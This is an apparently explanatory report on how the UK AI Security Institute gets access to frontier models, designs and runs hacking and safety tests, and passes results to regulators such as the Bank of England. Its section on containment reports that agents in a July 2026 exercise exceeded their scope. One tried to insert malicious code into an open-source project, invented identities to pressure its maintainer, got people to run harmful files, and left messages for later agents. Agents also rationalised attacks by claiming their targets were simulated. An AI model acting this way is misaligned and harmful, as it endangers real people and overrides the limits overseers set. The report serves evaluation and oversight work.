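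The agreement also has to cover harm that the test itself causes. In a July 2026 exercise, AISI gave agents internet access and switched off their cyber classifiers to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. Some agents acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation. OpenAI reported that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. AISI had named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, so written instructions were not enough. A company that lends out a model without its classifiers can reasonably ask for technical barriers, someone with the authority to stop the test, and a deadline for reporting an incident. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made and acknowledged that work remained.

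A company may trust AISI's engineers with a finding but not a foreign government or a regulator that is investigating the company. AISI and the company could agree in advance on several versions of the results, such as a full report for AISI, a summary of the dangers for named regulators and a short public statement.

**When can the hub publish?** OpenAI supports publication by outside assessors after it has reviewed their text for confidentiality and accuracy. This review can improve a report, since the company may know that testers used the wrong settings. But without a time limit, the company can also use the review to block publication. AISI published its post about Astra's simulated attacks 25 days after OpenAI released the model, when customers were already using it. An agreement could give the company ten working days to object in writing, after which the hub would publish its report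 with any objection attached.

AISI and a company may disagree about a result, for example if AISI believes a model can break into hospital networks and the company believes the test was unrealistic. They could agree in advance to repeat any disputed test together under settings both accept, and the company could promise that a senior executive will respond in writing before launch. If the company still launches the model, AISI can inform ministers or publish its view. But if AISI's criticism is harsh, the company could refuse it access to the next model.

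### The access dispute of 2026

AISI's access to models depended on the US government as well as on the companies' willingness to cooperate. Earlier in 2026, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a set of American organisations but did not give it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

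British officials initially told the Financial Times that the decision pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. But Anthropic's announcement indicated that the US government had a part in it. The company wrote that it was coordinating with Washington to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

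On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until an American review was complete. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the senior administration official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out." An unnamed British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

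On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the government said this followed work with the developers and Washington. But the only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

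The people involved have confirmed on the record that AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 in September, that it tested Astra before release, and that it was testing new models by 12 October. The reports of a White House request come from unnamed officials, but these officials are from both governments, so the request quite likely existed. Politico wrote that the White House had "asked" the companies to stop sharing, while Butcher wrote that it had "ordered" them to, so it remains uncertain how much choice Anthropic had. The official's claim about "every new frontier model" fits poorly with AISI's early test of Astra, unless American agencies had finished their own review by then.

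Cavanaugh and Camilleri give the length of the interruption as 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. By 11 October, 40 days had passed since the launch of Mythos 5.1, and Narayan did not say whether AISI had since received it.

A hub that loses early access can usually still test a model after release, although that didn't help with Mythos 5.1. It can also learn what closed models can do, after a delay, by testing open-weight models. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Since anyone can download an open model and examine its activations, no company or foreign government can withdraw that access. But the hub would learn about a new danger months after the closed model's public release, too late for the developer to prevent it.

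### Legal powers to demand access

The European Union has given its regulator a legal right to much of what AISI has to request. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, in several steps:

1. The Commission can demand documents and information from the company.
2. If the information isn't enough to judge whether the company is following the law, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.
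3. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn.
4. If the company refuses information or access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also helps with early notice, because a company must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, which can be well before launch. The access that testers would then receive is less definite. Under the EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, a company's own evaluators should have access that includes reasoning traces and activations, as appropriate. Apollo wants guidelines that specify what outside evaluators should get. Until the Commission writes them, a company could argue that ordinary access is enough, and a long legal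 dispute would use up the time for testing.

Britain is considering a narrower measure, a clause on AI that the government tabled on 19 October as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill sets security duties for essential services such as energy and health. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause should help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow.

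Commentators disagree about how much power the clause grants. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to test their own models and punish refusal. In her view, the law could cover a developer as a critical supplier once an energy company or data centre uses its model. In *Cyber security*, Miller described a much smaller power, to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

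Miller reads the power as beginning only after something has gone wrong. Smith thinks it would let the government demand tests, but probably only of models that an essential service already uses. It is not clear on either reading that the power would have given AISI access to an unreleased model such as Mythos 5.1. The bill was not yet law at the start of December. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reported that the government still planned to pass it, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* described it as upcoming.

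### Whether compulsion would work

The main argument for a legal power to require access is that it would apply to companies that don't want to cooperate, whose models may well be the ones that most need testing. It would also remove a disadvantage for companies that do cooperate, because their competitors would face the same delays. And AISI could publish an unwelcome result with less worry about losing access to the company's next model.

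The drawback of legal compulsion is that it can hardly make a company helpful beyond supplying the model. Testers often need an engineer to explain why the model keeps failing to use a tool, or to mention that an earlier version did something strange last week. A company that fears a fine may provide only what the order specifies. With a deadline of a few weeks, AISI could then have less useful access than it has now.

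This is a reason to keep the voluntary agreements and add a legal power to compel access when a company refuses. A company that already shares its models would notice little change. The power should cover documents and a version of the model with the safeguards off, since an order can define both fairly precisely. Access to early versions and experimental methods should be left to negotiation.

A power of this kind is much weaker against a foreign company. The EU applies its rules to any company that puts a model on its market, wherever the company is based, and can fine it or restrict sales. Britain could do the same. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. But Britain's market is smaller than the EU's, so the threat of exclusion would put less pressure on companies. Britain would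 also harm itself by excluding a model that its own companies need to defend their networks.

Smith warns that rules already slow the arrival of new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no law on frontier AI safety, so much of its 7% must have other causes. The EU differs from Britain in many other rules, so the four-point difference is at most a rough guide to how many more releases companies would delay or withhold under a stricter law.

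Market pressure also works only on products that a company wants to sell in the country. In September, Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 outside the United States, so Britain had no sales to block. If the US government forbids a company to share a model and the British government orders it to, the company will almost certainly obey the US government, which can reach its offices, staff and computers. Britain could fine the company afterwards but would still not have the model. For unreleased American models, an agreement with the US government that AISI will receive each model after a fixed period of US review would help more than a British law. A law would be most useful for models already on sale in Britain, including those whose developers have never let AISI test them.

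## Running an evaluation with outside experts

Even when a company shares a model before release, the AI Security Institute (AISI) may have only a few weeks to test it, so its staff try to do most of the work before the model arrives. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024, describes their method. They write, review and approve the experiments in advance, along with a draft report that shows what kinds of claim it will make. They leave only the final prompts and settings until they have the model. This saves time and makes it harder for a team to choose the analysis with the most striking headline after seeing the results.

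### Choosing the models and the threats

AISI concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide. It admits that this could miss dangerous systems, such as, perhaps, a small model trained mainly on biological data. A model can also become more dangerous after release, when the company connects it to new tools or an outsider finds a better way to prompt it, so a hub needs to retest models.

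Some risks now emerge while companies are still developing their models, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). A test just before release comes too late for these risks. A company's staff may let a model work on the company's code and computers well before AISI sees it. AISI wants to develop better practices for this period with the companies but isn't seeking to impose requirements.

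The team then turns each risk into a specific scenario, with an attacker, a target and the steps between them. Suppose the risk is that a gang with little technical skill could shut down a hospital. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, knows how such gangs usually get in and where they get stuck, and the hospital's engineers know which systems patients depend on. Together they might conclude that the gang can already buy stolen passwords but rarely gets from an office computer to the servers that run those systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI) should then test whether the model helps with that step, using prompts that read like a beginner's. AISI suggests copying such prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced people and a model.

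The team should also decide beforehand which results would count as dangerous, because otherwise a company that dislikes a result can argue afterwards that the threshold was too low. In the long term, AISI aims to define thresholds of dangerous ability, attach a set of tests to each one, and state in advance which scores would cross it.

Private testers can't do some of this work alone. An intelligence agency may know that a particular group is trying to make a weapon and which stage it keeps failing at, but the agency won't tell a start-up. In biology and chemistry the test itself can be hazardous, because a good marking scheme lists the correct steps and the common mistakes, and a thief might learn more from it than from the model. AISI therefore works closely with the security services. In 2024 its external advisory board included the director of GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser,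 according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. A 2026 New York Times article, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, described a staff of roughly 100 that included weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers.

Outsiders can't check secret test questions, just as they can't check the NSA's benchmarks, so it makes sense to keep only the tests that need it secret. A hub can use public material to measure how well a model writes software or persuades people.

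### Dividing the work

The company knows its model best, so AISI asks for the company's internal results and for regular technical discussions with the company's testers before and during an exercise. If the company's testers got the model to solve a problem and AISI's testers can't, AISI has probably set something up badly. But the company shouldn't write AISI's questions or train a model on them, so AISI suggests that companies guarantee not to log what AISI's testers send.

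Third-party evaluators can run tests that need no secrets, and it is useful if some of their work overlaps with the hub's. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, similar tracking of software engineering tasks by METR, a research non-profit, implies a doubling every 4.2 months. The two organisations use different tasks, so the agreement makes it less likely that either trend comes from a quirk in one team's tests. However, both measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so any error in that method would affect both results.

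### Building the tasks

In the simplest tests, subject experts write open-ended questions and a marking scheme that states what a correct answer must contain, and a second AI model marks the answers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) checks the marking model against scores from human experts. These tests are cheap enough to cover a whole field, but AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, which don't resemble the way people really use a model.

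Experts can also question the model directly. Sometimes they ask for help with each step of a fixed scenario, such as a particular crime. At other times they give the model only a goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. Direct questioning teaches them more about how the model would behave in practice, but they usually have time to try each scenario only once.

In an uplift study, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others use existing tools such as internet search. This measures how much the model changes what a person can do, which is what the hub most wants to know, but it is slow and the task has to be harmless. To study whether a novice could grow a dangerous virus, for example, participants might grow a safe one. Biologists then have to judge whether the same steps are difficult in both tasks.

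To test agents, AISI often uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find data hidden in a target computer. A program can score these automatically. Designers can also give partial credit for intermediate steps, so that they notice when models are getting close to a dangerous ability that none has yet.

### How hard to push the model

The right amount of elicitation depends on the attacker in the scenario. A novice would type ordinary questions, while a hostile state could retrain a stolen model and build software around it. AISI's testers try better prompts, extra training, and tools such as internet access or a program that helps the model recover from errors. They tune their setup on one set of tasks and measure on another, because tuning it on the test tasks would make the model look better than it is.

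Results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. To compare models over time, AISI caps each of its shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Even with this cap, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, which AISI rates at eight or more hours of expert work each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. Capped results therefore understate what an attacker with money to spend could do, but without the cap the models pass so many tasks that AISI can no longer calculate the trend.

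To meet short deadlines, AISI starts with tests that require few resources and runs more intensive ones only if the early results raise concerns. In 2024, it described this approach as a pilot.

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, some questioning by experts | One to two weeks |
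| Elevated | Full testing by experts, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks |

A mistake in the first tier can end the process too early. If the automated questions fail to bring out a model's knowledge of biology, nobody calls in the biologists. The AI Security Institute says it is an open question how well the cheap tests predict the results of the expensive ones. A hub could find out by sending a few randomly chosen models to the next tier, even when the first tier raised no concern.

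All three tiers together could easily take more than a month. AISI has considered doing most of the testing on an earlier version of the model that is similar enough to the one the company will release. AISI's best-known test shows how hard it is to judge that similarity.

### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's test network, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company's computers. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* says it has four subnetworks and about twenty machines. The agent starts with access to one part of the network and has to explore, gain more privileges, move from machine to machine and take over the whole network. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

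The human baseline is partly based on estimates. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its shorter hacking tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, which it says could be too high or too low. The 20-hour figure is also an estimate. It is accurate enough to show that the attack would take a skilled person days of work, but not to show that a model is, for example, twice as fast as a person.

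In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and its performance was still improving as it approached that limit. In May the institute reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

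It is tempting to conclude that the newer version was twice as good. But ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For an observed rate p in n attempts, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 3 successes out of 10, the interval is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 out of 10, it is (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so both versions could have had the same true success rate, such as 45%.

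Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it is better to estimate the difference itself. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives a range from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. At the full token limit, those attempts would use more than 4 billion tokens per version.

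The newer version of Mythos Preview was probably better. It completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger one given to participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations. AISI's ten attempts are too few to measure how large the improvement was. AISI's April result probably came from the early version and, if so, it understated the capabilities of the model those organisations were using.

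A small improvement in reliability could also double the completion rate. If the 32 steps were independent and the model had one try at each, raising its success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the share of attacks it completes from 30% to 60%. Real steps are not independent and a model can often try again, but small gains in reliability still add up over a long attack. This is partly why one version of a model can look harmless on such a test and the next can complete it.

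Three successes are enough for some purposes, since even one proves that the ability exists. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that it is much harder to tell how far the ability carries over to other settings. The simulated company had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is a good reason to warn small organisations with weak security. It doesn't establish that the model could take over a bank whose staff watch the network day and night. AISI reached the same conclusion and is building networks with active defences.

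### Keeping the test contained

A hub that tests hacking ability has to stop the model from hacking anyone. AISI runs its agents on virtual machines separated from its other systems. This separation held in the July 2026 exercise, but AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they targeted real people and organisations.

The exercise compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also tried to persuade other people to run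 harmful files, and one left messages that later agents found and used. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented it.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved such actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not reliable rates for either model, because the runs were not independent and a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. Some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

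The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI had no system for watching the runs as they happened. The first alert came on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour. Some of the tasks were faulty and wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the permitted scope, but agents with correct instructions also went beyond that scope. AISI hadn't specifically told agents to leave the rest of the internet alone or not to deceive people.

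The deeper mistake was that AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved. As recently as December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That finding may well have been true, but it was a poor guide to models released seven months later.

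AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. Eastern Eye reported that it also suspended further tests of Mythos and informed the NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. AISI had promised three changes:

- Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and network controls limit what an agent can reach.
- A monitoring system watches each run and can flag or block actions outside the task.
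- Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and they check that it can solve the task by the intended route.

By 1 October AISI had made these changes with the NCSC's help and could resume most of its testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also planned to have METR review the incident independently. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, similarly recommends that testers give agents few permissions and passwords that expire quickly, rehearse an emergency shutdown, and not rely only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

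Tighter controls make the tests somewhat less realistic. An agent that can't download a tool may fail at an attack that a criminal with the same model would complete. A hub can recover much of the lost realism by copying the tools and reference material an agent is likely to need into the sealed network before the run.

### From results to fixes

Someone has to read the records of what a model did, because the score alone can be misleading. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial control systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to cross first, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial controls. A long run can produce far more text than a person can read. AISI has released Transect, a free tool that helps reviewers follow an agent's work and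 check their interpretation against the record.

Reviewers also have to decide how much weight to give a model's own explanation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July task in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

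The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model wrote that it believed the situation was simulated. This is the right default, since a model that uses bad arguments to convince itself that a target is fake could do the same outside a test. It is less clear how often this would happen. The people in the recreated task were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even if its reasons were not. A hub cannot safely run the same experiment on real people, which is why the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

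AISI then reports its findings to the company. Xander Davies, who leads one of AISI's teams that attack safeguards, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problem and report back. His team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. A useful report includes the exact exchange that got past the safeguards, the settings and how often it worked, so that the company's engineers can reproduce the result. AISI may have to leave out why an answer is dangerous if the reason is classified, and in 2024 it was still working out how to share such findings.

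AISI should then test the fix by repeating the original attack and trying related ones that the company hasn't seen. Suppose AISI finds twenty wordings that get past a filter, reports ten and keeps ten back. If the company's fix stops all ten reported wordings but only two of the others, the filter has mostly learned the examples, and an attacker would get past it by rephrasing the question.

The last step is to publish the results. AISI published its Mythos Preview results six days after Anthropic announced the model, and The Indian Express noted that security experts cited them widely. The results included the number of attempts, the token limit and the defences missing from the test. Without these details, readers could easily have mistaken 3 out of 10 for the chance of a successful attack on their own company. A hub should withhold prompts that would help an attacker, but it can publish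 much of its method. AISI released an Engineering Playbook for other evaluators in July 2026, according to its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Whether testing changes what companies release

The government claims that AISI's tests make models safer before the public gets them. In its annual report for 2025–26, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the department credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has also described working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before models are widely used.

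Some of these reports very likely led to fixes. Davies described the exchange first-hand, and a company has little reason to ignore a working attack that a government reports to it. But a count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how many were serious, how many the company already knew about, or whether the fixes held. If a company's own testers would have found the same flaw a week later and fixed it before launch, AISI's report didn't change the release.

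In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general method for getting past a model's safety rules) had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. A rise from ten minutes to nearly seven hours, for example, would be 40-fold. AISI's first published tests, in spring 2024, had found that even basic jailbreaks worked on public models, so the safeguards on at least some models have improved.

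The figure doesn't show who improved the safeguards. Companies have their own testers and can learn from outside researchers and from attacks by users. They also have commercial reasons to avoid a scandal, and would probably have strengthened their safeguards to some extent without AISI. The figure understates the improvement if AISI's testers became more skilled between the two tests, and overstates it if the later safeguard was simply of a kind they hadn't seen before.

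Even a 40-fold improvement may not stop a determined attacker. Seven hours of skilled work is a serious obstacle for a casual attacker but a trivial one for a hostile state, and anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it immediately. The government acknowledged that every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass and that protection varied between companies.

It would also be useful to know whether AISI's findings affect when, or whether, companies release a model. The December announcement mentions fixes but names no company that delayed or cancelled a launch. A company can adjust a filter at little expense, but it loses revenue and gives competitors time if it delays a release, so its willingness to adjust filters is weak evidence that it would delay.

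The access dispute of September 2026 created a small natural experiment, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations without AISI's tests. If AISI receives the model, it could count the remaining flaws and compare that number with the number it usually finds in a model after its first round of reports. One model would not prove much, especially since Anthropic may have tested it more carefully because AISI hadn't. AISI and the companies could learn more by keeping a shared log that records, for each flaw, whether the company already knew about it, what the company changed, whether the fix worked when retested, and whether the launch date changed. AISI could publish the totals every year without company names or technical details.

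## Passing results to sector regulators

When AISI reports a flaw in a model's safeguards, the company can repair the model. But if AISI finds that a model is good at breaking into old banking software, only the banks and their suppliers can repair the software. AISI has no authority over them, so it has to reach them through bodies that do, such as the Bank of England. Those bodies can rarely act on a test score alone.

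### Why the same score means different things

If told that Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network, a banking supervisor would want to know whether banks run similar software, how soon their staff would notice an intruder and how quickly they could repair the weakness. An energy regulator would ask whether an intruder could get from the office computers to the equipment that controls a power station. Engineers may be unable to update that equipment without shutting the station down. A medicines regulator would learn almost nothing from the result about an app that uses the same model to suggest doses, because the app's safety depends on the patient records it can read, its maker's instructions to the model and whether a tired doctor checks the answer.

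The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, takes a similar view of hacking. Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders depends on how much further the models improve, how quickly attackers get hold of them and how quickly firms repair their systems. AISI can measure how fast models improve and how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It can't see how long a bank takes to install an update, but the bank's supervisor can find out.

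Repair speed makes a large difference. The British government runs a monitoring service that scans the internet-facing systems of 6,000 public bodies. The UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* reported in February 2026 that the median time from alert to repair had fallen from 50 days to 8 for weaknesses in the domain name system, which turns website names into the numbers computers use. Suppose that scanners find ten new weaknesses a week. If they arrive steadily, the number open at any moment is the weekly arrivals multiplied by the average repair time in weeks, a result known as Little's law:

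- With a 50-day repair time, 10 × 50/7 ≈ 71 weaknesses are open at once.
- With an 8-day repair time, 10 × 8/7 ≈ 11 are open at once.

For other kinds of weakness, the service cut the median repair time only from 53 days to 32, which would leave about 46 open. The real backlogs are probably larger, because the formula uses the mean repair time but the government published medians. A few weaknesses usually stay open for months, which pulls the mean above the median.

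Suppose a new model cuts the time attackers need to turn a known weakness into a working attack from 30 days to 2. An organisation that takes 8 days to repair a weakness goes from no exposure to 6 days of it, and one that takes 50 days goes from 20 days of exposure to 48. AISI's finding about the model would be the same for both, but the first organisation may only need to repair its most important systems faster, while the second may have to disconnect some of its own.

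AI also helps people find weaknesses. The Bank notes that Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in a single month, about 20 times its normal number. If an organisation faces 200 new weaknesses a week instead of ten, an 8-day repair time leaves about 229 open, and it would have to repair each one in two and a half days to get back to 71. If its staff can't keep up with new weaknesses, Little's law no longer applies and the backlog grows every week.

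### The case for testing in context

Six months after AISI opened, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) argued that nobody can assess the safety of an AI system "in a vacuum". The institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, had interviewed dozens of people who work on evaluations, along with experts on safety in fields such as pharmaceuticals. A medicines regulator can weigh the benefit of a new cancer drug against the harm because it knows roughly who will take the drug and at what dose, but a general-purpose model could end up in a homework helper or a hospital. A product's developer may also make small changes that undo the model's safety features, and a test of the original model would then be a poor guide to the product.

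Ada wanted AISI to work with well-funded sector regulators on methods for testing particular products, including whether they work. It suggested starting with tools the government was itself piloting, such as Red Box, an assistant for civil servants. It also wanted AISI and the regulators to have legal powers to block releases, and warned that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?*, published in July 2024, is the fuller study behind the argument. Ada's associate director Andrew Strait said in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* that regulators should be wary of basing policy on evaluations alone.

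The main reply is that a small hub can't do all this and should keep to the most severe risks. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported having two dozen researchers that February. Assigning three people to each of ten sectors would have required more than its entire staff. Medicines regulators already employ doctors and know how to run trials, but they lack secret knowledge of weapons programmes. If AISI moved its biologists to medical apps, the apps might be tested somewhat better, but possibly nobody outside the companies would check whether a new model could help someone make a virus.

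The Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada) is right that testing a model can't establish that a product is safe, but that doesn't mean AISI should lead the product tests. AISI could test the abilities that matter to every sector and share its methods with regulators, who would test the products. This would work only if regulators employ people who can use those methods. In May 2026, Ada was still asking governments and regulators to develop more mature evaluation capabilities, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

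AISI has mostly kept to severe risks. Its first published tests, in spring 2024, covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and systems that act on their own, and it moved further from everyday harms when it was renamed in 2025. It has made its security tests more realistic, for example by simulating industrial controls. But a simulated plant doesn't show how long a particular energy company takes to repair its software. In finance, the Bank of England added that kind of context itself.

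### How the hacking results reached the banks

On 1 April 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, said that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that put the system at risk. It warned that this could change quickly, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview soon afterwards, and AISI published its results within a week.

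The Bank already had a forum for such news, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which banks and public authorities plan for disruption. By 13 April the Bank intended to discuss Mythos there with the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that the group met on 22 April and declared the industry "prepared".

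On 15 May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement to the firms they regulate. They wrote that current models could already hack better, faster and more cheaply than a skilled practitioner. They told firms to make sure boards understood the risk, to fix weaknesses faster and more often, and to keep track of the outside software in their networks. They said firms should also consider automated defences and be able to recover quickly from an attack. They referred firms to CMORG and the NCSC for technical guidance. The statement added no expectations beyond the existing rules.

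The Bank's July report used AISI's results in more detail. In one AISI test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish a task that takes an expert around 12 hours. The Bank of England also passed on AISI's caveat that its simulated networks had no active defenders. It then described three possible futures:

- In the best case, firms repair weaknesses as fast as people find them, but constant updates put a strain on staff and sometimes cause outages.
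- In the middle case, large banks defend themselves well, but an attack on a shared supplier, or on a telecoms company, disrupts several of them at once.
- In the worst case, attackers quickly get much better models and firms adapt too slowly. The backlog of known weaknesses grows, and attackers use the same one against many firms or suppliers.

AISI could not have written these scenarios from its tests, because they depend on which suppliers the banks share and what happens to payments when a supplier shuts down. The Bank also saw a danger that firms will break their own systems by rushing repairs, which a hacking test can't measure.

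The Bank of England is building AI scenarios into its cyber tests of the financial sector and planned to consult on managing cyber risk. It also asked whether firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch in an isolated environment. That month it set up a forum for major institutions to share their experience of using frontier AI for defence. The Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) lists the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC as participants but does not mention AISI.

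The NCSC mainly turned the findings into advice. It told organisations to fix known weaknesses quickly, control access to their systems and prepare to recover from attacks. In June, the NCSC and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI's hacking abilities were developing over months, not years. In November, it advised Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, as Reuters reported.

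In September the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that recent incidents in AI tests had reinforced its calls for firms to prepare, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*. The Bank's leaders differ in how much they emphasise new rules. Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden signalled in June that AI agents need specific regulation, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). Harding's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026) reported that in September Governor Andrew Bailey wanted people to understand and control powerful systems before turning to regulation.

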